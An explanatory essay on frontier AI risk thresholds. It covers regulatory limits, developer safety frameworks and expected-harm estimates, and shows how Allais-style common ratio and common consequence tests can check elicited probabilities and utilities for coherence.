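# Testing elicited probabilities and utilities for coherence when setting AI risk thresholds

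## What an AI risk threshold needs from elicited judgements

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm that someone will accept. Regulators of aircraft, ships and nuclear plants have used such limits for decades. Governments and AI companies now debate them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A threshold for frontier AI would set how likely a harm of a given size may be before a developer has to hold a system back or make it safer.

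Setting an AI risk threshold requires judging how probable a harm is and how bad it would be compared with the system's benefits. The worst harms have not happened yet, so records of past accidents cannot provide either estimate, and whoever sets the threshold has to ask people. Decision analysts use the term elicitation for obtaining a person's probabilities or utilities through structured questions.

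The answers often conflict. A person may accept a 5% chance of disaster under one wording but only 1% under another that is logically equivalent. An analyst therefore tests the answers for coherence, which means agreement with the laws of probability or the axioms of expected utility. Coherent answers can still be badly wrong about the world, but incoherent answers support several thresholds at once, so whoever words the question in effect chooses the threshold.

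### Limits on risk and limits on capability

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) collected limits from other industries to see what AI regulators could learn from them. In US aviation, the probability of failures that would "prevent continued safe flight and landing" should be at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

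Both limits specify a unit of exposure, an hour of flight or a year of running a plant, and "one in a million" means very little without one. The range of harms covered matters just as much. US rocket-launch rules once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic release and blast. A later rule replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the sum of the old limits. If someone answers "30 in a million" to a vague question about "the risk from a launch", they could mean the risk from one hazard but be taken to mean the total, an error of about a factor of three. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a twelve-month period might fit the business cycle, but note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would fall outside it.

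A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safety measures, and it serves as a proxy for a risk threshold. One of OpenAI's, for instance, applies to a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, and it specifies neither a probability nor a number of victims. The proxy is imperfect because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what resources they have and how well society has prepared. But ability is much easier to measure than risk, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

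A risk model links the risk threshold to a capability threshold by mapping the pathways from an AI model's capabilities to harm. The developer states the acceptable risk, uses the risk model to estimate the risk at each level of capability, and sets the capability threshold where the estimate would exceed that limit. A company that tests only capabilities therefore still relies on value judgements to set the limit and probability judgements to estimate the risk, even if it guessed them instead of eliciting them.

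Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from elsewhere, but this may not work for AI. Many regulators have the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, however, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found limits ranging from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year, depending on the industry and the country. Limits for such accidents usually tighten as the number of deaths rises, which raises a separate coherence problem. Koessler and colleagues also doubt that any other industry has benefits comparable to those AI may bring. If they are right, a regulator has to weigh AI's harms against its benefits directly, which requires utilities as well as probabilities.

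### Where AI thresholds stand

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable without adequate mitigation. They could define these thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of deployment. Most chose capabilities, but setting a capability threshold still requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) observe in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that capability evaluations can encode an implicit tolerance for risk that outsiders have trouble seeing.

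Legislators have put numbers on severity. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model's escape from control. New York's original law instead referred to "critical harm" to 100 or more people, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's definition almost word for word. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according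 to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Both laws describe probability with only two adjectives. Two developers could disagree in good faith about whether a chance of one in a thousand per year, or one in a million, is "material". California requires large developers to publish a framework describing their thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. The legislators have therefore supplied half of a risk threshold, as the term is used here, and left developers to supply the other half, the probability, or omit it.

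Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, and none expressed its tolerance as severity times probability. Some did describe severity. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it includes thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. xAI's figure for misuse is more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages. The two differ by a factor of at least ten in deaths and a hundred in dollars. That difference would matter a great deal if either company had also stated what probability of such an event it would tolerate.

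Stelling and colleagues graded only published frameworks, so a company with private numbers would get no credit for them. They also graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. More recent evidence is narrower but supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) set out the cyber thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI side by side. Anthropic's new version had dropped its cyber category, and OpenAI's wording describes abilities. Google DeepMind's wording, "additional expected harm at severe scale", comes closest to a risk threshold, but it gives no figure for the probability or the scale.

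### Misuse thresholds as expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose to translate all such wordings into one unit. For each pathway by which someone could misuse a model, they define expected harm as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. They compute this with the AI system and without it, take the difference, and add up the differences over all pathways. The total is the extra harm per year to expect from the system.

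In an invented example, criminals attempt a certain attack 10,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. Expected harm is then $1 billion a year. If a new model raises the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm becomes 12,000 × 0.03 × $5 million, or $1.8 billion, so the model adds $0.8 billion a year. A further multiplier accounts for how the model is released. It is 1 for access through a public interface, lower for vetted users, and possibly higher for weights that anyone can download.

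Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime as a whole causes $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under their central assumptions, a developer of a model that can carry out a full network intrusion would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of public access to keep the added harm under $1 billion a year. That figure is less exact than it looks, because they describe their parameters as their own priors, chosen for illustration, and want to replace them with estimates from a structured expert elicitation. They use the calculation to inform the choice of capability thresholds and leave release decisions to a fuller assessment. They also warn that their annual totals are not directly comparable with California's single-incident figure. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

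The proposal is still an advance on phrases like "meaningful uplift", because it specifies which probabilities someone has to estimate. But it lacks two things needed to set a limit. The first is a term for benefits. The second is a way to distinguish a sure loss of $1 billion from a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion, which it treats as equal because the expected harm is the same. Many people would consider the latter far worse, because a society can absorb the smaller loss but might not recover from the larger one. Stating how much worse requires a utility scale, on which the badness of a loss need not grow in proportion to the dollars lost.

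### Lotteries, utility and the independence axiom

A lottery, in decision theory, is a list of outcomes with the probability of each. A sure outcome is a lottery with a single entry. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted sum of those numbers:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The expected-utility rule ranks lotteries by the sum of their outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the outcome's probability. A person's utilities are whatever numbers make this ranking match the person's preferences between lotteries, if any numbers do, and they do not measure pleasure or money.

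John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s what conditions a person's preferences must satisfy for such numbers to exist. The usual modern statement has four axioms. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two lotteries, judging one better or both equally good. Transitivity requires that someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as D, also ranks A at least as high as D. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than D, some mixture of A and D is exactly as good as B.

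Continuity has a practical effect on the threshold. Someone violates it if they would refuse any chance of human extinction, however small, for any benefit other than preventing extinction itself. Their threshold is zero, and asking them more questions about utilities won't change it. They would also have to refuse a cure for cancer that added one in a trillion to the risk, so it is worth asking whether they really hold this view.

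The fourth axiom is independence, and most of the trouble in testing utilities comes from it. Take any lotteries A, B and R, and any number α greater than 0 and no greater than 1. Then:

A is at least as good as B if and only if αA + (1 − α)R is at least as good as αB + (1 − α)R.

The expression αA + (1 − α)R stands for a mixture in which the person faces lottery A with probability α and lottery R otherwise. Under independence, a person who prefers A to B must still prefer the mixture containing A when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Suppose a regulator prefers safety plan A to safety plan B for a certain model, then learns there is a 90% chance the developer will cancel the model for commercial reasons, in which case neither plan will be used. Independence requires her to still prefer A.

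That example illustrates the usual reason for accepting the axiom. If the developer cancels, she gets the same result whichever plan she chose. Her choice matters only if the project goes ahead, and then she gets either A or B, and she already prefers A. The cancelled branch also cannot make A more or less attractive in the way that butter makes bread more attractive, because a person can have bread and butter together but only one branch of a lottery happens.

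The argument depends on two disputable assumptions. The first is that the person choosing should treat a two-stage lottery as equivalent to a one-stage lottery with the probabilities multiplied out. The second is that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on what might have happened instead, so giving up a certainty matters only because it changes the odds. Many people regularly choose as if they rejected one or the other. Whether or not those patterns are errors, anyone who computes a threshold from a utility question relies on independence.

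Preferences that satisfy all four axioms determine a person's utility function except for its zero and unit, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. An analyst can therefore set the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 without assuming anything about the person. The threshold formula is a ratio of utility differences, so it gives the same result whichever zero and unit the analyst chooses.

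### The break-even probability

Reduce a deployment decision to three outcomes. G is a good deployment, with the benefits and no disaster. S is the status quo, in which the developer holds the system back. C is the catastrophe. The person ranks G above S and S above C. Deploying leads to C with probability p and to G with probability 1 − p, while holding back leads to S for sure. Deployment is at least as good as holding back when

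(1 − p)u(G) + p·u(C) ≥ u(S).

Move the terms in p to one side:

u(G) − u(S) ≥ p(u(G) − u(C)).

Divide by u(G) − u(C), which is positive. Deployment is acceptable as long as p is no greater than

p* = (u(G) − u(S)) / (u(G) − u(C)).

This is the break-even probability. The numerator is the utility that successful deployment would add to the status quo, and the denominator is the difference in utility between the good outcome and the catastrophe. If u(C) = 0, u(S) = 0.95 and u(G) = 1, then p* = 0.05 / 1, or 5%. Moving from S to C loses 0.95 and moving from S to G gains 0.05. The loss is nineteen times the gain, so the person needs odds of at least nineteen to one that things go well.

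The resulting limit is very sensitive to u(S). Raising u(S) from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the break-even probability from 10% to 1%, and most people would struggle to explain why they said 0.95 and not 0.97. The problem is worse at the scale of the nuclear limits. A break-even probability of one in a million requires u(S) = 0.999999, and I doubt that anyone can judge a utility to six decimal places.

The formula also ignores the risk of holding back, which is often real because a competitor may release a similar system anyway. Suppose the status quo carries a chance b of the same catastrophe. With u(C) = 0 and u(G) = 1, the break-even probability becomes 1 − (1 − b)u(S). For b = 1% and u(S) = 0.95, that is 5.95%, so the developer may add 4.95 percentage points to the existing 1% risk. Koessler and colleagues prefer limits on the added risk where AI worsens an existing danger. They also note that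 if each company counts its rivals' expected recklessness in the baseline, each can use it to justify being reckless too.

### Three ways to ask for a utility

Everything now hangs on u(S), and analysts have three standard questions for finding it.

Direct rating is the simplest way to elicit the utility of the status quo. The respondent places the status quo on a scale where the catastrophe is 0 and the good deployment is 100, and an answer of 95 becomes u(S) = 0.95. The question involves no gamble, so the analyst has to assume that the rating matches the utility the respondent would use to choose between gambles. A scale of whole numbers is also too coarse for strict limits, because the highest rating below 100 is 99, which implies a break-even probability of catastrophe of 1%.

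The certainty equivalent is the sure outcome a person finds exactly as good as a given gamble. The analyst offers an even chance of G or C and asks which sure outcome would match it. Under expected utility, that outcome has a utility of 0.5. This works well for money, because the respondent can adjust the amount, but for the future of a society the analyst first has to write out a ranked series of intermediate outcomes. Reaching the status quo, at 0.95, also takes several rounds. A second even gamble, between G and the first answer, gives an outcome worth 0.75, and further rounds give 0.875, 0.9375 and 0.96875. It therefore takes five questions to bracket the status quo, and errors in each answer carry over into the later ones.

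In the probability equivalent method, or standard gamble, the analyst instead fixes the sure outcome S and varies the probability q of the best outcome, G, against the worst, C, until the respondent finds the gamble exactly as good as S. Since u(G) = 1 and u(C) = 0, u(S) = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q. If the respondent settles on a 95% chance of G and a 5% chance of C, then u(S) = 0.95.

A citizens' panel or a survey would most naturally ask, "What chance of catastrophe would you accept for these benefits?" The respondent compares keeping the status quo for certain with a gamble between the benefits and the catastrophe, and names the chance of catastrophe at which the two are equally good. This is a probability-equivalent question, with the answer given as 1 − q instead of q. Since p* = 1 − u(S) on this scale, the answer is the break-even probability itself.

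The answer tells us where the person would switch in that exact choice, and we need no theory to use it there. But a regulator will also use the number where the status quo has risks of its own, where the developer may cancel the project anyway, or where the model is one of several sources of the same danger. Applying the answer to those cases requires expected utility theory, and its independence axiom in particular. People who violate independence often treat certainty as special, and because the question includes a sure option, any extra weight they give to certainty directly affects the limit. An analyst can't avoid this problem by choosing whichever of the three questions seems easiest, since in practice they tend to give different answers.

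### Who supplies which number

Whether to deploy depends on whether p, the estimated chance of catastrophe, is below p*, the chance at which deployment stops being worthwhile. Different people should supply the two numbers. A specialist in malware or virology may know a lot about whether an attack would succeed, but this gives her no special standing to decide how much danger the public should bear for faster medical research. If she reports only that the risk is "acceptable", nobody can tell whether she thinks the catastrophe is unlikely or the benefits are enormous, and nobody can test either judgement.

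Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate source for the limit, and Raman and colleagues call for many groups to deliberate on it. But Stelling and colleagues found that no company documented a process for setting its risk tolerance, and almost all scores for seeking outside guidance were zero.

Incentives are another reason to keep the roles apart. A company that has already built a model has an incentive to find its risk acceptable, so the limit should be fixed beforehand. Once the limit is fixed, the company may be tempted to lower its estimate instead, because a low enough p will pass any threshold. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate among separate assessors so that no single assessor controls the final number. For a biological attack, one would judge the idea stage, another the acquisition of materials, and others the later steps up to release.

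Harm per success, the h in expected harm, can depend on a value judgement, even though it is a factual input in the formulas. Experts can estimate it when harm is measured only in dollars of damage, but if the total must also cover deaths, somebody has to decide how many dollars of damage count as equal to one death. California's 50 people or $1 billion comes to $20 million per casualty if read as such a rate, though nothing in the statute suggests that legislators meant it that way.

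Questions to the people whose values count should therefore state the probabilities and ask respondents to take them as given. A respondent who privately thinks the catastrophe impossible will accept a stated 5% chance of it because he treats that chance as zero, so his answer will reflect his own forecast as well as his values. Suppose the experts supply only probabilities, which run from 2% to 8%, and the panel supplies only values for u(S), which run from 0.90 to 0.99. The limit then lies anywhere from 1% to 10%, and the same model passes or fails depending on whose answers the regulator uses.

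## The common ratio and Allais tests applied to utility questions

Panel members who value the status quo differently will produce different limits, and no consistency check can settle that disagreement. But a single member's limits can also differ by a factor of ten or more, depending on which gamble the analyst presents. Two kinds of paired choices, devised by the economist Maurice Allais in the 1950s, can reveal this inconsistency. Many people's answers to them contradict expected utility theory. With small changes, an analyst can use both to check a question about acceptable risk.

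### Allais's choice pairs

Allais published the better-known example in 1953. The prizes are in French francs of the time, when 100 million francs bought roughly $285,000. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives the two choices as follows:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100 million for certain | 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million, 1% chance of nothing |
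| Second choice | 11% chance of 100 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of 500 million, otherwise nothing |

Allais thought that very prudent people would take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. In a poll he ran in 1952, 46% of respondents gave answers that conflict with expected utility, and in experiments in the 1970s the share ranged from 27% to 61%.

This pattern is appealing because the riskier option in the first choice carries a 1% chance of getting nothing when the person could have been rich for certain. In the second choice, she will probably get nothing either way, and a 10% chance of winning looks much like an 11% chance.

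Yet no utility function fits both answers. Preferring the certain 100 million in the first choice means that

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0).

Subtract 0.89u(100) from both sides:

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring the riskier option in the second choice means that

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0).

Subtract 0.89u(0) from both sides:

0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100).

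This is the reverse of the earlier result, whatever utilities the person attaches to the three prizes.

A certain 100 million is equivalent to an 11% chance of 100 million plus an 89% chance of the same amount, so both options in the first choice contain an 89% chance of 100 million. The second choice differs only in that this shared 89% pays nothing. In both choices, the remaining 11% offers either 100 million or a gamble with a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million, and under independence the shared part can't affect which the person prefers. The common consequence effect is a shift in choice when one shared outcome replaces another.

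Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, ran a version of the test that makes it harder to miss what the options share. They asked 156 money managers to choose between prizes that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, both options paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell. If it rose by 30 to 35 points, the safer option paid $25,000 and the riskier one paid nothing. If it rose by more than 35, the safer option paid $25,000 and the riskier one paid $75,000. The second problem was the same, except that both options paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell.

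In the first problem 68% took the safer option, and in the second 77% took the riskier one. Making both choices violates independence, and 53% did so. The respondents worked with money for a living, and the problem contained no stated probabilities for them to misread. The standard theory of regret doesn't explain the result either. It compares the two options in each problem event by event, and they pay the same whenever the index rises by less than 30 points, so neither choice gives cause for regret in that event.

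### The common ratio pair

Allais's other example shrinks the chances of winning in both options by the same factor. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, tested a simple version with prizes in Israeli pounds, when a typical family earned about 3,000 pounds a month. Offered 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, 80% of the 95 respondents took the certain 3,000. When both chances were divided by four, to a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the 20% chance of 4,000. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% of them must have switched from the smaller prize to the larger one.

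If u(0) = 0 and u(4,000) = 1, the first choice implies u(3,000) > 0.80. The second implies 0.20 > 0.25u(3,000), so u(3,000) < 0.80, which contradicts the first. The common ratio effect is this kind of shift in choice when the analyst multiplies both chances of winning by the same factor. According to Mongin, studies generally find it more often than the common consequence effect.

Kahneman and Tversky also presented the same choice in two stages. The respondent has a 75% chance of leaving the game with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where she gets either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000. She has to choose before the game starts. Multiplying the chances gives the 25% and 20% options above, but 78% of 141 respondents now chose the 3,000. They seem to have ignored the first stage and answered as if they had already reached the second.

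Two wordings of the same odds produce opposite majorities, so the wording of a test matters a great deal. This also makes it less certain that people who make Allais's choices are violating independence. Mongin explains that someone who doesn't treat the two wordings as equivalent can keep independence between the stages and still make those choices. Most decision theorists blame independence anyway, partly because doing so makes alternative theories easier to build.

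### From prizes to a limit on catastrophe

An analyst can turn the common ratio pair into a test of a risk limit by replacing 3,000 with the status quo S, 4,000 with the good deployment G, and winning nothing with the catastrophe C. The analyst first asks the ordinary probability-equivalent question, in which the respondent names the probability p of catastrophe that makes deploying exactly as good as keeping S for certain.

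Later in the session, the analyst adds a condition. The respondent's decision will take effect only with probability r. Otherwise the catastrophe happens for unrelated reasons, whatever she decides. She again names the chance of catastrophe she would accept from deploying, given that her decision takes effect. Under expected utility, she finds the two options equally good when

r·u(S) + (1 − r)u(C) = r[(1 − p)u(G) + p·u(C)] + (1 − r)u(C).

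The last term is the same on both sides, so it cancels. Dividing by r then gives u(S) = (1 − p)u(G) + p·u(C), the equation for the first question. Independence therefore requires the same p for every r above zero.

The common consequence test changes what happens when the decision doesn't take effect. In one version the catastrophe follows, as above. In the other the status quo continues, as it would if the developer cancelled the project for commercial reasons. The (1 − r) term cancels in this version too, so p must again be the same. With r = 0.5 and a trial value of 5% for p, the three questions look like this once the analyst has multiplied out the chances:

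| If the decision doesn't take effect | Holding back | Deploying |
|---|---|---|
| (It always does) | S for certain | 95% G, 5% C |
| Catastrophe | 50% S, 50% C | 47.5% G, 52.5% C |
| Status quo | S for certain | 47.5% G, 50% S, 2.5% C |

A respondent whose limit is 5% should find the two options in each row equally good. If she prefers holding back in the first row and deploying in the second, she shows the common ratio effect. Comparing the second row with the third gives Allais's test. Allais's numbers correspond to r = 0.11 and a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of catastrophe.

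The analyst should vary p in each row and find the point where the respondent switches. A single choice at a fixed p detects a violation only if p falls between her two limits. The Kahneman–Tversky numbers amount to a 20% risk of catastrophe. Someone whose limit moves from 0.4% to 10% between questions would refuse 20% both times, so she would pass the test even though her limits differ by a factor of 25.

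Stating the chances in one stage, as in the table, is the stricter test. In the two-stage wording, many respondents will probably ignore the first stage and repeat their earlier answer, as most of the 141 did. That repetition shows only that they set aside the branch they couldn't affect. A regulator's real options are rarely divided into stages, and she may read only that the total risk is 3% with deployment and 1% without. A few questions are still worth asking in two stages, because the answers help explain inconsistencies. If the two-stage answers match the sure-option answer and the one-stage answers don't, the respondent is probably failing to multiply out the chances, and an analyst can show her the multiplication and ask again.

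The one-stage wording also needs care because it combines catastrophes with different causes. Suppose a respondent thinks a disaster caused by a deployment she approved is worse than an equally deadly one caused by a stranger. For her, the 52.5% chance of C in the second row covers two outcomes with different utilities, so a shift in her answer may not violate independence. The analyst can describe C by its consequences and ask respondents to disregard who caused it, though some won't be able to.

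### How probability weighting moves the limit

The most common explanation for these shifts is probability weighting, which means treating a stated probability p as if it were another number w(p) when choosing. In rank-dependent utility, a generalisation of expected utility, the weights apply to cumulative probabilities. List the outcomes of a lottery from best to worst, x₁ to xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The value of the lottery is

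V = π₁u(x₁) + π₂u(x₂) + … + πₙu(xₙ),

where π₁ = w(p₁) and, for every later outcome,

πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁).

Each outcome's weight is therefore the weighted chance of getting something at least that good, minus the weighted chance of getting something strictly better. The function w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1, so the weights add up to 1. If w(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. Weighting cumulative probabilities avoids a defect of the 1979 theory, which could rank one lottery above another that was better in every respect.

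Tversky and Kahneman proposed a weighting function for gains with a single parameter γ:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

The estimate of γ comes from 25 graduate students, who each spent three hours choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median was 0.61, which makes the probability weighting curve steeper near 0 and 1 than in between. This shape reflects the students' answers. The median student valued a 95% chance of $100 at $78, so lowering the chance from 100% to 95% reduced its value by $22. Lowering it from 75% to 50%, a change five times as large, reduced its value by only $16.

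Now give a respondent this weighting function and the utilities from the earlier example: u(C) = 0, u(S) = 0.95 and u(G) = 1. Deploying is worth w(1 − p), since only G has any utility. In the sure-option question she finds the two options equally good when

w(1 − p) = 0.95.

Under expected utility, 1 − p would be 0.95 and her limit would be 5%. But w(0.95) is only about 0.79, so she values a gamble with a 5% chance of catastrophe much less than the status quo. The weight reaches 0.95 only when 1 − p is about 0.9963, so her limit is about 0.37%. A 0.37% chance of catastrophe affects her choice as much as a 5% chance would under expected utility.

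When her decision takes effect with probability r = 0.5 and catastrophe follows otherwise, holding back gives a 50% chance of S and deploying gives a 0.5(1 − p) chance of G. The condition becomes

w(0.5(1 − p)) = 0.95 × w(0.5).

Since w(0.5) ≈ 0.4206, the right-hand side is about 0.3996. The weight of 0.4587 is almost exactly that, so 1 − p = 0.4587/0.5 ≈ 0.917 and the limit is 8.3%. Her utilities haven't changed, but the acceptable risk is more than twenty times higher. Repeating the calculation for other values of r gives this table:

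| Chance that the decision takes effect (r) | Limit under expected utility | Limit with probability weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5% | 0.37% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 2.3% |
| 0.90 | 5% | 3.2% |
| 0.50 | 5% | 8.3% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 9.9% |

The limit rises fastest when the background risk is near zero. A background risk of 1% roughly triples the risk she'll accept from deployment, because she has already lost the certainty that she weighted so heavily. A developer could get a lenient limit from this panel member by reminding her, truthfully, that a rival might cause the same catastrophe anyway.

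If the status quo continues when the decision doesn't take effect, the result is even stricter than in the sure-option question. The deployment lottery now has three outcomes: G with probability 0.5(1 − p), S with probability 0.5, and C with probability 0.5p. Holding back is worth 0.95, and the rank-dependent formula gives

w(0.5(1 − p)) + 0.95[w(1 − 0.5p) − w(0.5(1 − p))] = 0.95.

The solution is p ≈ 0.18%, so in the common consequence test at r = 0.5, the same respondent names that probability in one version and 8.3% in the other.

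These figures are illustrations, and the smallest ones are the least reliable. Tversky and Kahneman claim a good fit only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, while the 0.37% result depends on w at 0.9963. They warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. Someone who treats any risk under 1% as zero would give a limit much higher than 0.37% in the sure-option question. The students also chose between sums of a few hundred dollars at most, which are far smaller stakes than a catastrophe. Still, the rows from r = 0.95 down use only probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and in those rows the limit rises more than fourfold, from 2.3% to 9.9%.

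The common ratio test can't detect some distortions. Suppose a respondent's weighting function is w(p) = p². Her condition for any r is r²(1 − p)² = 0.95r². Because the r² cancels, she names a limit of 2.5% every time, and an analyst who ran only this test would conclude that she satisfies expected utility and that u(S) is 0.975. Her actual u(S) is 0.95. The common consequence test reveals the problem. At r = 0.5, her limit is about 1.3% when the other half of the probability leads to the status quo, and 2.5% when it leads to the catastrophe. A protocol therefore needs both tests, even though the second requires respondents to evaluate a three-outcome lottery.

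### Catastrophe as a loss from the status quo

The calculation so far gives the catastrophe a value of zero and counts every better outcome as a gain. Few people would think of it that way, because they already have the status quo. To them, a good deployment is a small improvement and the catastrophe is an enormous loss. In their 1992 theory, Tversky and Kahneman apply separate weighting functions to gains and losses, and multiply losses by a factor for loss aversion, the tendency for losses to matter more than equal gains. The weighting function for losses has the same form as the one for gains, with a median parameter of 0.69, and the median loss-aversion factor was 2.25.

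Put the reference point at S. The good deployment is then a gain of 0.05 and the catastrophe a loss of 0.95, which loss aversion raises to 2.25 × 0.95 ≈ 2.14. With w⁺ for gains and w⁻ for losses, the respondent is at her limit in the sure-option question when

0.05w⁺(1 − p) = 2.14w⁻(p).

This gives p ≈ 0.4%, nearly the same as before. In the r = 0.5 question, both options carry a large chance of the loss, so what counts is how much deployment adds to its weight:

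0.05w⁺(0.5(1 − p)) = 2.14[w⁻(0.5 + 0.5p) − w⁻(0.5)].

Here the limit is about 3.1%, compared with 8.3% in the gains-only calculation. The gap between the two questions shrinks from a factor of about 22 to a factor of between 7 and 8.

Whether to include the factor of 2.25 depends on whether u(S) = 0.95 already reflects loss aversion. It may do so if the respondent viewed the catastrophe as a loss when she answered the question used to obtain it, and multiplying by 2.25 would then count her loss aversion twice. Without the factor, the limits are 1.3% and 6.7%.

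| Calculation | Sure status quo | r = 0.5, catastrophe otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 5% | 5% |
| Weighting, all outcomes as gains | 0.37% | 8.3% |
| Weighting, catastrophe as a loss | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| The same with loss aversion of 2.25 | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| Loss aversion of 2.25 without weighting | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The respondent in the last row takes probabilities at face value but weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. Her condition is 0.05(1 − p) = 2.14p in both questions, so she gives 2.3% both times. The tests for independence therefore can't detect her loss aversion, although it has more than halved her limit. Detecting it requires a different check, such as describing the same outcomes once as gains over the catastrophe and once as losses from the present.

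All the loss calculations also assume that the reference point stays at S. When a question begins with a 50% chance of catastrophe regardless of the decision, some respondents may stop thinking of the status quo as something they have. For them, reaching S would be a gain, and their answers could be closer to the gains-only row. To find out which row applies, an analyst has to ask respondents how they thought about the question.

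### Utilities that depend on the probability in the question

Analysts had the same problem when measuring utilities for ordinary outcomes. Under expected utility theory, a person has one utility curve, and analysts should recover the same curve whichever gambles they use. While analysing his poll, Allais noticed that some people's curves changed with the type of question, and according to Mongin, later studies repeatedly confirmed this.

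McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, criticized the standard methods because they "generate utility functions that depend on the probability levels used". An analyst who builds the curve from 50% gambles therefore gets a different one from a colleague who uses 75% gambles. McCord and de Neufville linked this dependence to the certainty effect, the extra weight people give to outcomes they are sure to get. They also objected that the usual chain of questions can magnify an early bias.

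Probability weighting produces both problems. Suppose a person's utility for money is exactly proportional to the amount, up to $100, and she weights probabilities as above. An even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $42 to her, since w(0.5) ≈ 0.42. The analyst, who assumes expected utility, records u($42) = 0.5. He next offers an even chance of $42 or $100, which she values at about $66, and he records u($66) = 0.75. If he had instead offered a 75% chance of $100 or nothing, she would have named $57, and he would have recorded u($57) = 0.75. The two methods assign the same utility to $57 and $66, although she prefers $66.

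The questions also give inconsistent and incorrect utilities for the status quo in the threshold problem. An analyst who takes the limits in the earlier table at face value would calculate a u(S) of 0.996 from the sure-option question, 0.917 from r = 0.5 and 0.901 from r = 0.25, even though the respondent's u(S) is 0.95.

As a remedy, McCord and de Neufville proposed comparing lotteries with other lotteries instead of with certain amounts. The r = 0.5 question with catastrophe otherwise is such a comparison, because neither option is certain, but the limit it gives for the respondent is too high, at 8.3%. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, point out that the lottery-equivalent method still needs the respondent to handle probabilities correctly. An analyst who dropped the sure option and asked only at r =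 0.5 and r = 0.25 would get 8.3% and 9.9%. He might easily attribute the difference to noise and report a limit near 9%, almost twice what the respondent's utilities support.

Probability weighting doesn't account for every inconsistency. In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) designed a test that even a person who distorts probabilities should pass. The analyst asks which sure outcome is as good as a 50-50 gamble, and later asks what probability of winning would make the gamble as good as that outcome. The answer should be 50%, because the person gives 50% the same weight in both questions and the distortion cancels. Yet Wakker and Deneffe cite the experiment as evidence that the standard methods give systematically different results.

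One possible explanation is that the respondent's reference point changes with the question. When the analyst fixes a sure outcome, the respondent may start to treat it as something she already has and see the gamble's bad outcome as a loss, which she can't do if she has yet to name the sure outcome herself. A question about the acceptable chance of catastrophe always fixes the status quo as the sure outcome, so this bias, if it exists, affects the most natural way of asking.

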